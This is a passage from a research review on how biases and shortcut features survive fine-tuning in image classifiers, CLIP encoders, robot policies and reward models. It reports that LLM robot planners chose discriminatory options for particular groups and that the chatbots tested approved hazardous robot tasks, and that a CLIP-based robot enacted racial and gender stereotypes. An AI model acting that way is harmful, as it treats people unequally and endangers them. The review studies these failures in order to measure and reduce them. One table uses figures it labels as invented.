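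Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues (2026), in *Bring Back Language to Actions*, restored most of a policy's lost ability to answer questions without retraining the backbone. They subtract the VLM's weights from the policy's and split the difference for each weight matrix into components, using singular value decomposition. A coefficient between 0 and 1 then sets how much of each component to add back to the VLM:

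$$W_{\text{merged}} = W_{\text{VLM}} + \sum_k \alpha_k\, \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top$$

Here $\sigma_k$ is the size of component $k$, and $u_k$ and $v_k$ give its direction. Setting every $\alpha_k$ to 0 gives the VLM, and setting every $\alpha_k$ to 1 gives the robot policy. Training adjusts only these coefficients, about 380,000 numbers, so that the merged model both imitates the policy's movements and produces captions like the VLM's.

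On VQAv2, a standard test of questions about images, PaliGemma scored 53.8, the policy π0.5 scored 8.2 and the merged model scored 48.7. The merged model averaged 90.2% success on three sets of robot tasks, compared with 91.3% for π0.5. A coarser version with one coefficient per layer scored 38.2 on VQAv2, but its robot success fell below 7%. The movement skills were spread over many components. With only the 16 largest components in each matrix, the merged model never succeeded at the robot tasks, and it needed 1,024 to pass 90%.

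This shows that much of the damage to question answering was unnecessary for control, since a nearby set of weights can do both. It doesn't show that π0.5 had retained the knowledge, because merging puts the VLM's original weights back. The robot tasks in this study also don't test whether the merged robot would use the restored knowledge when it acts, because they involve familiar manipulation skills that π0.5 already performed well without it.

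## Spurious features that survive fine-tuning in image models

Fine-tuning can erase knowledge that a developer wants to keep and still leave unwanted features in place. The clearest evidence that unwanted features survive comes from image classifiers. These need little enough compute that researchers can pretrain the same network twice, with and without a particular bias, and fine-tune both versions on the same data. Whether the bias survives depends mostly on what the fine-tuning data contain and how much of the backbone can change.

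### A yellow square on the dogs

In the experiment described earlier, Salman and colleagues added a yellow square to a fraction of the photographs, such as one in ten, in ImageNet's 118 dog classes. They didn't change the labels, so the square became a clue that a picture showed a dog. The biased network and its control were both ResNet-18s, and the fine-tuning data at first contained no squares.

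Their measure comes from research on backdoors, which are triggers that an attacker hides in a model. It is the probability that adding the square makes the classifier $C$ get an image wrong that it would otherwise get right:

$$\Pr\big[\,C(T(x)) \neq y \;\big|\; C(x) = y\,\big]$$

Here $x$ is a test image, $y$ its correct label and $T(x)$ the same image with the square added. If a network classifies 900 images correctly and adding the square makes it misclassify 90 of them, the rate is 10%. The square can also hide part of an object, so it will sometimes cause the control to misclassify images too.

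When fine-tuning trained only a new final layer, the square consistently misled the biased network more than it misled the control. When fine-tuning updated every layer, the difference was smaller but persisted, as the span argument would suggest.

Adding the square to more dog images in the pretraining data made the pretrained network more sensitive to it. After fine-tuning, however, sensitivity showed no clear relation to the number of squares. At least in this setting, the strength of a bias in the pretrained network was a poor predictor of how much of it would remain after fine-tuning.

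Full fine-tuning removed the bias when the researchers balanced the new data by adding squares at random to images from every class. With the backbone frozen, some of the bias remained.

They also repeated the basic experiment, with no squares in the new data, on several other standard architectures. The bias carried over in all of them when the backbone was frozen. With full fine-tuning, the square affected every other architecture less than it affected ResNet-18, so the main full fine-tuning results come from the most susceptible network they tried.

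### Cues that occur in real photographs

Salman and colleagues also tested biases more natural than yellow squares. Using MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, they pretrained a network to tell dogs from cats on photographs in which people appeared with the dogs but never with the cats. They pretrained a control network on photographs without people, then fine-tuned both networks on 485 photographs of each animal, also without people. The network pretrained on the biased photographs still responded strongly to people in test images, whether or not its backbone was frozen during fine-tuning.

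Another test had networks tell old faces from young ones in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. In the biased pretraining data, 80% of the young faces belonged to women and 80% of the old faces to men. The control network's pretraining data had equal numbers of all four combinations of age and gender. The researchers fine-tuned both networks on 10,000 other faces, in which gender did not predict age. One version of this data contained only women, another was 80% women, and a third had equal numbers of women and men.

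The network with the biased start remained more sensitive to gender than the control in every version, even with full fine-tuning. This differs from the yellow-square result, possibly because the square is a separate patch, while age and gender affect many of the same parts of a face. A network that learned about age partly through gender may encode the two together, which would make them harder to separate later.

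Salman and colleagues also looked for biases that ImageNet already contained. An ImageNet network is more likely to predict "tennis ball" when a yellow circle is added to an image, and "cowboy hat" when a hat is drawn on. Like the chain-link pattern described earlier, both cues skewed the predictions of networks fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 but not of networks trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch. The circle had the same effect after fine-tuning on photographs of aircraft, birds and scenes. These results show that ordinary pretraining can make networks sensitive to such cues, but the overlaid patterns are crude and don't show how often a real photograph would trigger the same errors.

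### More new data and better-balanced data

In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) argue that developers can usually correct an inherited bias by choosing the fine-tuning data carefully. They pretrained one ResNet-50 to tell men from women in CelebA. As controls, they pretrained three others, one each to recognise hats, fringes and chubby faces. They then fine-tuned all layers of each network on 1,024 images to detect one of 11 other attributes.

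Bias here is the difference between women and men in the false positive rate, for example in how often the network reports eye bags on a face that has none. The backbone trained only to recognise gender produced no more bias than the most biased control for seven attributes, but it produced more for earrings, brown hair, blond hair and eye bags. Such a backbone is an extreme case, so the seven null results are fairly reassuring.

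Three factors affected how much bias carried over:

- **Correlation.** The effect was larger when the attribute was more strongly associated with one gender in the new data. The regression coefficient was 2.19, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 3.85.
- **Salience.** The effect was larger when gender was easier to learn than the attribute. To measure this, the researchers trained a network on images in which the two always coincided and tested which one it had learned better. The coefficient was 1.30, with an interval from 0.27 to 2.34.
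- **Amount of new data.** The gap between the gender-trained backbone and the control disappeared at about 512 images for earrings and about 4,096 for eye bags.

The two coefficients come from only 22 observations, two for each attribute, so they show the direction of the effects better than their size. The thresholds are also approximate. Earrings showed some inherited bias in the test with 1,024 images, even though the two backbones appeared to converge at about half that number.

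With the full dataset of about 130,000 images, the gender-trained backbone, the control and a network trained from random weights all reached similar accuracy and bias. All three could still be biased, since they can learn the same correlation from the new data. With little data, the network trained from random weights was less biased than the pretrained ones but also much less accurate.

More data did not always help. In a version of COCO built so that objects strongly predicted people's gender, going from 1,000 to 10,000 images widened the gap between a gender-trained backbone and a control. The researchers suspect that the network kept relying on the correlation because it was so useful for the new task.

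Changing the composition of the new data was often more effective. In one test, the researchers fine-tuned MoCo, a backbone pretrained without labels, on 1,024 images. Women made up 20% of the people with eye bags, and in some runs the researchers raised this share, either by using different photographs or by giving some of the existing ones more weight. In the table, AUC is the probability that the network ranks a random face with eye bags above one without.

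| Women among people with eye bags | Different photographs: AUC | False positive gap | Reweighted photographs: AUC | False positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 30% | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 0.34 |
| 40% | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.17 |

Moving from 20% to 30% removed about two fifths of the gap without lowering AUC when different photographs were available. With only 128 images, the composition had to change more. A better-balanced dataset also introduces less bias of its own, so the table can't show how much of the backbone's bias the new data overwrote. That matters little to a developer who only wants a fairer classifier.

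Wang and Russakovsky found a similar pattern when the backbone's pretraining data had too few examples of some kind of object. They fine-tuned on 128 photographs, 10% of which came from Dollar Street, a geographically diverse collection of household objects. On other Dollar Street images, a backbone pretrained on ImageNet scored 8.4%, compared with 13.1% for one pretrained on more diverse photographs. When they raised the Dollar Street share to 20% by replacing about 13 photographs, the ImageNet backbone scored 21.7%.

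### Why the two papers disagree

Wang and Russakovsky suggest that Salman and colleagues reached a different conclusion because they froze layers. This explains part of the difference, since freezing layers preserved the yellow square's influence when the new data were balanced. But Salman and colleagues also tested full fine-tuning, and biases often survived that too.

| Unwanted feature | Its place in the new data | Frozen backbone | Full fine-tuning |
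|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow square | Absent | Bias survives | Weaker bias survives |
| People beside dogs | Absent | Bias survives | Bias survives |
| Yellow square | Present, unrelated to the label | Some bias survives | Bias disappears |
| Gender, when judging age | Present in two of three versions, unrelated to the label | Bias survives | Bias survives |
| Gender, when detecting eye bags | Present, correlated with the label | Not tested | Inherited part fades by about 4,096 images |

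A more important difference is whether the fine-tuning data contained the unwanted feature. Wang and Russakovsky's portraits showed both men and women, so fine-tuning could adjust the network's response to gender. Most of Salman and colleagues' datasets contained no squares, people or chain-link patterns. More data of the same kind would probably have done little to remove the network's biases about those features, although fine-tuning can change a deep network's response to a feature as a side effect.

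The amount of data doesn't explain the CelebA age result, because 10,000 balanced faces is well above the 4,096 at which the eye-bag effect faded. The experiments differ in other ways, including the architecture and how the researchers chose the training settings. Salman and colleagues' backbone had also learned the task it was later fine-tuned for, using gender as a shortcut, whereas Wang and Russakovsky's had learned only gender. Building a new eye-bag detector during fine-tuning may be easier than repairing an existing age detector, but neither paper tests this.

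*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* shows that fine-tuning on a few images may be enough to avoid a shortcut if each image contradicts it. In CelebA, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so a network can use gender to predict hair colour. The researchers copied photographs of women and edited only the hair in each copy, changing blond to another colour or the reverse. They then fine-tuned CLIP, an OpenAI network pretrained to match web images with their captions. CLIP was more robust when fine-tuned on 64 of these images, all of women, than when fine-tuned on the whole of CelebA. Networks trained from random weights needed many more edited images to reach comparable accuracy, which suggests that pretraining supplied the ability to generalise from women to men.

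However, pretraining did not protect against shortcuts in the new data. The researchers tinted ImageNet photographs so that the colour predicted the label. Without this clue, pretrained networks lost about as much accuracy as networks trained from scratch to the same initial accuracy.

### What newer encoders carry

Since 2023, much of the research has moved from ImageNet classifiers to CLIP and similar encoders, which learn from hundreds of millions or billions of captioned web images. Developers often freeze these encoders or use them without further training, assigning each image to the class whose description matches it best. Many recent studies therefore measure which shortcuts an encoder has, and fewer test whether full fine-tuning removes them.

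*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) reports that railway tracks make CLIP likely to answer "locomotive" or "bullet train", even when the labelled object has nothing to do with trains. Larger encoders don't reliably solve the problem. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 public CLIP-type models without fine-tuning them, so the models' errors can't have come from fine-tuning data.

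In the UrbanCars test, models classify vehicles as city cars or country vehicles. Each picture combines a vehicle with an urban or rural background and an object such as a traffic light or a cow. Worst-group accuracy, which is a model's accuracy on the combination it handles worst, had a rank correlation of only 0.05 with the number of weights, compared with 0.68 for ImageNet accuracy. Three models within about two percentage points of each other on ImageNet had worst-group accuracies of 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4%.

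The pretraining data were a better predictor of worst-group accuracy. On UrbanCars, the rank correlation between that accuracy and the size of the pretraining dataset was 0.41. Models trained on one curated dataset of about 2 billion image-text pairs averaged 78.7%, against 54.1% for an unfiltered dataset of similar size. The two averages cover different architectures, so curation may not account for the whole gap, but models with the same architecture also tended to do better when pretrained on larger and curated datasets.

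*From What to How* (2025) reaches a more favourable conclusion, finding that CLIP resists spurious correlations better than linear classifiers do and that larger versions resist them better still. It tested ImageNet classes against misleading images, whereas UrbanCars combines two shortcuts. Sarridis and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.48 with model size on a test with a single shortcut, but it did not hold when they compared models that differed only in size.

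### Correcting a frozen encoder

*Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues, 2026) shows that a developer can sometimes correct a bias without changing the encoder. Salman and colleagues' results might suggest that a frozen backbone makes a bias permanent, but newer encoders have much richer features. A linear classifier on CLIP's frozen features reached 81.2% overall on UrbanCars but only 38.7% on the worst group. The training pictures contained the two shortcuts, so the low worst-group score reflects both the new data and the backbone.

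CLIP's features also depend heavily on the background. Pairs of pictures with the same class and type of background had an average cosine similarity of 0.630. Changing only the background lowered this to 0.589, and changing only the class lowered it to 0.584.

Mertia and colleagues looked for pairs of pictures from different classes that CLIP placed unusually close together. Of these pairs, 94.8% shared a background, an accompanying object or both, compared with 18.1% of all pairs from different classes. They trained a single linear map on CLIP's features to push such pairs apart and pull distant pictures of the same class together. A linear classifier on the adjusted features scored 90.6% overall and 81.2% on the worst group. CLIP's original features evidently contained enough information about the vehicles, but the ordinary classifier did not use it.

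Other corrections made results worse. Three methods that use a language model to guess the shortcut from the class names scored between 3.2% and 11.3% on the worst group. Giving two of these methods the true shortcuts raised their scores only to 17.7% and 21.0%. In CLIP's features, the direction for background overlaps with the direction for object, so removing one probably leaves part of the other for the classifier to use.

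The share of counterexamples in the new data also matters when the encoder is frozen. On BFFHQ, an age-classification test with a demographic shortcut, an ordinary linear classifier's worst-group accuracy was 78.0% when 0.5% of the training faces went against the shortcut and 92.0% when 5% did.

### Shortcuts that people cannot see

Some inherited cues are invisible to anyone inspecting the images. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) studies the faint traces that cameras and image compression leave in pixels. These traces can correlate with content because, for example, photographers tend to use longer lenses for football than for plots of land.

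In one study, researchers recompressed ImageNet with 22 combinations of JPEG settings and assigned one combination to each class. They varied how often a picture received its class's combination instead of a random one, and trained a ResNet-50 on each version. The stronger the link, the more an image's compression interfered with recognising its content. The networks also became better at identifying other traces, such as the make of the camera. Another experiment varied the natural link between captions and camera settings in three sets of 6.4 million web images, and again a stronger link produced more interference.

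This is close to an ideal control because only the correlation in the pretraining data changes. However, the tests use frozen features, so they don't show whether fine-tuning would remove the sensitivity.

In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) followed a feature through full fine-tuning. An attention head is a component that determines which parts of an image a layer draws on. In a Vision Transformer pretrained on ImageNet, one head focused on corner text instead of the lungs in 123 of 200 chest X-rays. After 15 epochs of fine-tuning every layer on X-rays, it still did so in 121 of the 123.

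This is good evidence that the attention pattern survived, though the small learning rates, reduced further for earlier layers, may have helped preserve it. It is much less certain whether the text affected diagnoses. In a separate classifier already fine-tuned on X-rays, disabling the head changed the prediction for 4.9% of the images with the corner pattern and 5.2% of the others. Disabling three such heads also had no effect specific to images with the pattern. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other components carry the same information. A simpler explanation fits the results equally well, which is that the classifier keeps the feature but makes little use of it.

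### From an encoder to a full VLM

A vision-language model can inherit shortcuts from its vision encoder. *SpurLens* (2025) compared how well Qwen2-VL recognises objects with and without a misleading cue. The difference in performance was similar, on average, for simple classifiers trained on the model's vision encoder alone, which suggests that the encoder is at least partly responsible. The effect varied greatly between object classes.

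Social biases do not carry over so predictably. In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) built ten VLMs from CLIP encoders with similar general performance but different levels of bias. They froze each encoder and the language model and trained only a small network to connect them. They compared the encoders' biases with the VLMs' biases in answering questions and writing captions. None of the 28 correlations was statistically significant, and the strongest was 0.61 (p = 0.06).

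With only ten models, a correlation would have to be about 0.65 to reach significance, so the study could easily miss a moderate link. Ramos and colleagues propose that training the connector makes the encoders' outputs more alike, because they must all fit the same language model. The measured similarity between the models' representations did rise, from 0.940 to 0.994. If this explanation is right, even a frozen encoder's bias can lose much of its influence when the layers above it learn from enough data.

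### Pretraining that reduces reliance on shortcuts

Starting from a pretrained network can also make a model less dependent on a spurious feature. Stojnić and colleagues found that randomly blurring images, changing their colours and converting some to greyscale during training greatly reduced sensitivity to traces left by cameras and compression. DINOv2, which uses the same alterations in pretraining, is among the least sensitive of the widely used encoders.

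*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) trains CLIP-type models to represent objects independently of their backgrounds. One test is Waterbirds, where models must tell land birds from water birds and the background usually matches the type of bird. The method beat every alternative it was compared with, and its accuracy on the worst group was nearly the same whether the background matched the bird in 95% of the training pictures or in all of them. When the match is perfect, the bird and the background predict the label equally well in the new data, so the pretrained weights largely determine which one the model relies on, as in the linear example where two features always agree.

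## Biased robot behaviour and where it comes from

When a robot favours one person over another or reaches for the wrong object, the cause may be its pretrained backbone, its demonstrations or both. Image classifiers can keep spurious features through fine-tuning, but this doesn't show that a robot's bias comes from its backbone, because robot recordings have strong biases of their own. The best-known studies of social bias in robots don't identify the source either, because they tested systems that use a pretrained model largely unchanged.

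### An audit of a robot that used CLIP

Hundt, Agnew and colleagues (2022), in *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes*, audited a policy that predates VLAs. It controls a simulated robot arm, using an overhead image and a command to choose where to grasp and where to let go. Its developers trained it by imitation on ten tabletop tasks and included a frozen copy of CLIP to help it relate commands to objects.

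In each trial, the auditors put two blocks on the table and gave a command such as "pack the doctor block in the brown box". Each block was covered with passport-style photographs of one person, and the two people always differed in race, gender or both. The 597 photographs came from a research database in which people had classified themselves. The 62 commands included occupations, identities, insults and neutral descriptions such as "person". The auditors ran 1.3 million trials of up to three actions each.

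Most of the commands have no right answer, because a face doesn't show whether someone is a doctor. Averaged over all commands, the robot packed 48.8% of the blocks showing men and 41.6% of those showing women. The rate was lowest for Black women, at 37.5%, 11.7 percentage points below the rate for Asian men. Of the 28 pairs of groups, 27 differed significantly, although with this many trials even a difference of less than one point can be significant.

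The auditors then looked for stereotypes by comparing each command with "pack the person block", after adjusting for how often the robot chose white men. The robot chose Black men about 10% more often when the command included "criminal", and Latino men about 10% more often when it included "janitor". It was less likely to choose women of every group for "doctor", and more likely to choose Black and Latina women for "homemaker".

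These differences between commands are the best evidence that the bias came from CLIP. If some photographs were just easier for the robot to pick out, it would favour them under every command, and the comparison with "person" would largely cancel out that preference. Demonstrations with household objects also probably did not teach the policy to associate a Black man's face with the word "criminal".

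The overall gap between men and women is harder to attribute. The layers trained on demonstrations also process the image, so they may respond to differences in brightness or contrast between the photographs. Hundt and colleagues conclude that CLIP encodes the injustice, but they didn't test the robot with a different encoder. A control would use the same demonstrations but an encoder pretrained on images and captions that lack these associations.

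### Language models deciding how to treat people

Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, tested language models as robot planners. They followed SayCan, a method in which a language model rates each action available to the robot. Given a prompt $i$ and a list of options, the robot takes the option whose description $l$ the model considers most probable:

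$$l^* = \arg\max_{l}\; p(l \mid i)$$

One prompt asks an office-cleaning robot to predict whether a room is clean, acceptable or dirty, and describes the occupant as, for example, "a blind person". The researchers varied the occupant's gender, ethnicity, nationality, religion, disability and age. They tested GPT-3.5, from OpenAI, and Mistral 7B, a small open model. The table lists some of the groups for which each model preferred a harmful option.

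| Decision | GPT-3.5 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Low trust in a co-worker | Blind, mute, paralysed, "gypsy" | Black, nonspeaking, Nigerian, American |
| Negative facial expression | Sadness for blind, paralysed and Palestinian people | Disgust for Jewish, Muslim and Christian people; fear for Arab people |
| Dirty room | People with ADHD, teenagers, "gypsy" | Black |
| Low rescue priority | White, able-bodied, atheist | White, able-bodied, American |

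GPT-3.5 usually gave the harmful option a probability near zero, but in the exceptions it gave that option a very high probability. Mistral's probabilities varied less between groups. It gave low trust a probability of about 35% for almost everyone, so a small difference could change which option was most likely. Rescue priority mostly went against the usual pattern of discrimination, since both models tended to put socially dominant groups last.

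When a robot had to choose which of two people to ask for help, GPT-3.5 strongly preferred people without disabilities for carrying a heavy box and for cooking dinner, and the type of disability made little difference. In a separate test of hazardous instructions, all four chatbots approved at least one harmful task.

The bias in these results must come from the language models or from the way the prompts framed the choice, because there were no demonstrations. GPT-3.5 also treated "gypsy" and "Romani" differently, although both words can refer to the same people, which suggests it picked up associations with particular words. However, the test assumes that a robot's software puts a person's identity into the prompt, and no robot acted on the answers.

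Both studies therefore show what happens when a robot uses a pretrained model's bias directly. The audited policy learned from demonstrations, but this training couldn't change CLIP. Neither study shows whether a social bias would survive when action training updates the whole backbone, as it does in many VLAs.

### Social bias after training on robot data

A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no test of whether a VLA fine-tuned on robot data treats people differently by race or gender. Tests may exist elsewhere, such as in developers' own reports.

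The closest experiment is in *HABIT* (2026), which introduces a dataset for robots that work around people. The paper trains π0.5 on six tasks, once with the original recordings and once with the faces blurred. Success rates never differed by more than one trial in 20 between the two versions, so the policy apparently didn't need faces to learn these tasks. But the experiment didn't compare groups of people, and blurring a face leaves other signs of identity visible. A policy can also have the same average success rate in both conditions and still serve some people worse than others.

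Weiner and Korpan (2026), in *Evaluating Social Reasoning in Embodied Vision-Language Models*, compared Google's Gemini Robotics-ER, a VLM specialised for robots, with published results for general VLMs. Gemini Robotics-ER beat GPT-4o-mini at detecting a robot's errors and competence but did worse on detailed social judgements. They note that they can't tell whether specialisation caused these differences, because the models come from different families. Comparing Gemini Robotics-ER with the general model it was built from would be more informative.

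Training a model to refuse inappropriate requests may not remove its bias. *When Pointing Becomes Profiling* (2026) studies an image encoder that locates whatever a text prompt describes. Training it only to abstain from inappropriate requests made it good at refusing but left its social bias unchanged. Reducing the bias took a separate training objective that encouraged the encoder to respond the same way across groups. A robot trained to refuse requests to find "the criminal" could still favour some people when it carries out ordinary requests.

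### A colour preference with two possible causes

Even biases that have nothing to do with people are hard to trace to their source. In *RoboView-Bias*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) had simulated robots grasp objects in 141 colours, viewed from many camera positions. The robots did best with highly saturated colours, which the paper attributes to preferences inherited from their VLMs.

This is plausible for the two systems that use a VLM as a planner, since neither learned from demonstrations of the task. One of them, MOKA, also relies on separate pretrained networks to locate objects. Replacing its VLM, Qwen-VL-Max, with GPT-4o barely changed its success rate across colours (from 22.9% to 23.9%) or its sensitivity to colour. Either both VLMs have a similar preference or another part of MOKA is responsible.

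The explanation is weaker for π0, which did learn from demonstrations. The researchers varied the object's position and shape and the wording of the instruction in those demonstrations but didn't randomise colour or camera position, so π0 could have learned to depend on the colours and views it saw. Training the same backbone on demonstrations with varied colours would help separate the two explanations.

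### Shortcuts learned from robot recordings

In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) trace a common failure to the robot data. In simulation, they told three policies trained on the Open X-Embodiment collection to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one part of the collection. All three consistently did a task found only in another part, picking up a Coke can.

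Open X-Embodiment combines recordings from different laboratories. Each laboratory tends to record a small set of tasks in its own scenes and from its own camera positions, with little overlap. A policy trained on this data can therefore infer the likely task from the background or camera angle and make little use of the instruction.

To measure the problem, let $u$ be the task and $v$ an irrelevant factor such as the camera viewpoint. Suppose the data consist of two equally large subsets that share no tasks or viewpoints, and that task and viewpoint are independent within each subset. The normalised mutual information, which is 0 when $u$ and $v$ are unrelated and 1 when each determines the other, is then

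$$\bar I(u,v) = \frac{4}{H(u_1)+H(u_2)+H(v_1)+H(v_2)+4}$$

where $H$ is entropy in bits, a measure of variety, and the subscripts denote the subsets. If each subset has one task and one viewpoint, every entropy is zero and $\bar I = 1$. If each has four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints, every entropy is 2 bits and $\bar I = 4/12$, or about 0.33. Adding variety within each laboratory weakens the shortcut but can't remove it while the subsets remain separate.

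Overlap between the subsets also helps. If one camera films only object 1 and the other films only object 2, $\bar I$ is 1. It falls to 0.4 if both cameras also film object 3 and each camera's recordings are split evenly between its two objects.

Xing and colleagues tested this remedy on a real robot arm. They fine-tuned π0 on recordings in which each camera viewpoint was paired with one object, then swapped the pairings. People rated, from 0 to 1, how strongly the robot followed the viewpoint instead of the instruction.

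| Fine-tuning data | Shortcut score | Success with swapped pairings |
|---|---|---|
| One object for each viewpoint | 0.60 | 20% |
| The same plus a third object filmed from both viewpoints | 0 | 75% |
| The same plus generated images from the other viewpoint | 0.15 | 55% |

Digitally swapping objects between scenes also reduced the shortcut. But more variety can make the problem worse if it creates new correlations. In simulation, a small VLA's success with new pairings fell to zero when the number of viewpoints rose from two to ten but each task had its own viewpoint.

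The simulated experiments also included a policy trained from scratch, without a VLM or language input. It learned the viewpoint shortcut too, so this failure doesn't require an inherited bias. However, the experiments don't show that the backbone is irrelevant, because the researchers deliberately used different settings for different models.

Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Contrastive Decoding for Robotic Foundation Models*, also blame robot recordings for spurious features. Moving a light reduced OpenVLA's performance by 36%, and moving a drawer handle reduced it by 32%. Their remedy works without retraining. It compares the policy's action probabilities for the original image $o$ with those for a copy $\hat o$ from which the target object has been erased:

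$$\pi^*(a \mid o) \propto \pi(a \mid o)\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid o)}{\pi(a \mid \hat o)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Suppose, as an invented example, that the policy gives a 60% probability to reaching towards a familiar patch of light and 40% to reaching towards the target. With the target erased, the probabilities become 80% and 20%. At $\alpha = 1$, the new scores are 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 and 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, so after normalising, the target's probability rises from 40% to 64%. Across nine simulated tasks, the method raised OpenVLA's average success from 16.8% to as much as 25.3%, and π0's from 63.9% to 69.6%. The correction doesn't depend on where a spurious feature came from, so these gains don't show whether the feature was inherited.

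### The same demonstrations with different backbones

In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of backbone affects how likely a policy is to learn such shortcuts. They trained several policies on the same two simulated tasks, with a different camera viewpoint for each task, and then swapped the viewpoints. In a second simulator, the irrelevant cue was the background colour instead of the viewpoint. The table shows how often each policy attempted the task that matched the cue rather than the instruction, with the standard deviation across three seeds.

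| Policy | Viewpoint cue | Background cue |
|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0% ± 0 | 0% ± 0 |
| SmolVLA with a randomly initialised action expert | 17% ± 28 | 100% ± 0 |
| SmolVLA with an older VLM as backbone | 45% ± 26 | 100% ± 0 |
| π0 | 99% ± 1 | 100% ± 0 |

SmolVLA is a small open VLA. The variant built on PaliGemma, the backbone of π0, was the most prone to shortcuts of the SmolVLA variants, so the shortcut rate doesn't depend on the demonstrations alone. The backbone's general ability did little to prevent shortcuts, since a version built on Qwen2.5-VL, the VLM with the best average benchmark results, also had a high shortcut rate.

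The evidence that the VLM itself has an effect is less clear than the range of results suggests. With the viewpoint cue, the gap between these two policies, 17% and 45%, is about the size of the variation between seeds. With the background cue, there was no gap. SmolVLA's earlier training on robot actions had a much clearer effect with the background cue, where the shortcut rate rose from 0% to 100% without it. A policy that avoided the shortcut could still fail at the task. SmolVLA succeeded in only 10% of attempts with swapped viewpoints and 5% with swapped backgrounds.

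Gerigk and colleagues blocked the action tokens' attention to different inputs, one layer at a time, to find out how the cue affects movement. In the early layers, visual information pushed the policies towards the task that matched the cue. In SmolVLA, later layers used the instruction to correct this, but the correction was weak or reversed in the policies that relied on shortcuts.

Task scrubbing, the proposed remedy, adds a small classifier that tries to identify the task from the visual features alone. As the classifier learns, reversed gradients train the visual features to make the task harder to identify. The instruction then becomes the more dependable guide to the task. For π0, the shortcut rate with swapped viewpoints fell from 99% to 0%, and success rose from 0% to 48%. The method was less reliable for π0.5, where one of three training runs kept a shortcut rate of about 90%.

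Linear probes could still identify the task from the visual features after scrubbing, so the policies had kept the information but relied on it less.

### Separating the two causes

A two-by-two experiment can measure the effects of backbone and demonstrations together. For example, a robot might have to hand a stethoscope to whichever of two people wears a doctor's badge. One backbone is an ordinary VLM, and the other had the same pretraining except that its images and captions showed men and women as doctors equally often. In one set of demonstrations, the doctor is always a man. In the other set, half of the doctors are women.

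The researchers train a policy for each combination and test it with a woman wearing the badge and a man standing beside her. A failure means that the robot hands the stethoscope to the man. **All the failure rates in this table are invented.**

| | Doctor always a man | Half of doctors are women |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone A (ordinary) | 60% | 10% |
| Backbone B (balanced) | 30% | 5% |

With balanced demonstrations, switching from backbone B to backbone A raises failures from 5% to 10%. These 5 percentage points are inherited bias that remained after training on data that contradict it. With backbone B, replacing the balanced demonstrations with skewed ones raises failures from 5% to 30%, so demonstrations can add 25 percentage points of bias even without a stereotype from pretraining.

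If the two effects added up, backbone A with skewed demonstrations would fail 5 + 5 + 25 = 35% of the time. It fails 60% of the time, and the extra 25 points are the interaction. A likely explanation is that the badge and the man's appearance predict the right action equally well in the skewed demonstrations, so the backbone influences which one the policy learns to use. Those 25 points can't be uniquely divided between backbone and demonstrations, because they appear only when both are biased.

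Whether there is an interaction also depends on the scale. Backbone A fails twice as often as backbone B with either set of demonstrations, so there is an interaction in percentage points but not in ratios. A developer can decide what to fix by comparing the failure rates in the table. For the policy that fails 60% of the time, balancing the demonstrations cuts the failure rate to 10%, while replacing the backbone cuts it only to 30%.

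Other results would be easier to interpret. If robots built on backbone A failed 40% of the time and those built on backbone B failed 10% of the time, whichever demonstrations they learned from, the difference would be inherited from the backbones. If both failed 40% of the time with skewed demonstrations and 10% with balanced ones, the difference would come from the demonstrations. The researchers should also run every test with the badge on the man, to check that the robot isn't handing objects to the wrong person at random.

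Each combination also needs several training runs, because the scores of Gerigk and colleagues' less consistent policies had standard deviations of more than 25 points between seeds. With a standard deviation of 25 points and three seeds per combination, each average in the table would have a standard error of about 14 points. The standard error of the interaction would be about 29 points, so an interaction of 25 points would be indistinguishable from chance. Reducing that standard error to 10 points would take about 25 training runs per combination.

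## Values that reward models and chatbots take from pretraining

Robot studies of social bias have not compared different backbones given identical later training. Christian and colleagues did this for the values of reward models, in the Llama and Gemma experiment described earlier. They also looked for the same difference in reward models that other developers had built.

### Scoring every one-word answer

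A reward model can score any response, so one can find its highest-scoring one-word answer by scoring every token in its vocabulary. Some of the same researchers had earlier done this with the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They tested two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preference data, one based on Gemma and the other on Llama. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the Llama-based model to variants of "Freedom".

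To measure more than a few striking words, Christian and colleagues used word lists that psychologists had compiled and validated. One list covers agency, or individual goals (freedom, success, ability), and another covers communion, or relationships (love, family, friendship). They tested ten leading open reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma, with 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. They then compared how highly each model ranked the words on each list.

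When the question asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. When it asked for the worst thing, both differences reversed, so it is unlikely that one family simply gives certain words higher scores whatever the question. The averages differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*), a medium-sized effect.

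On average, communion words outnumbered agency words among the ten highest-scoring tokens in both families, so the families are less opposed than the contrast between "Love" and "Freedom" makes them look. The Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

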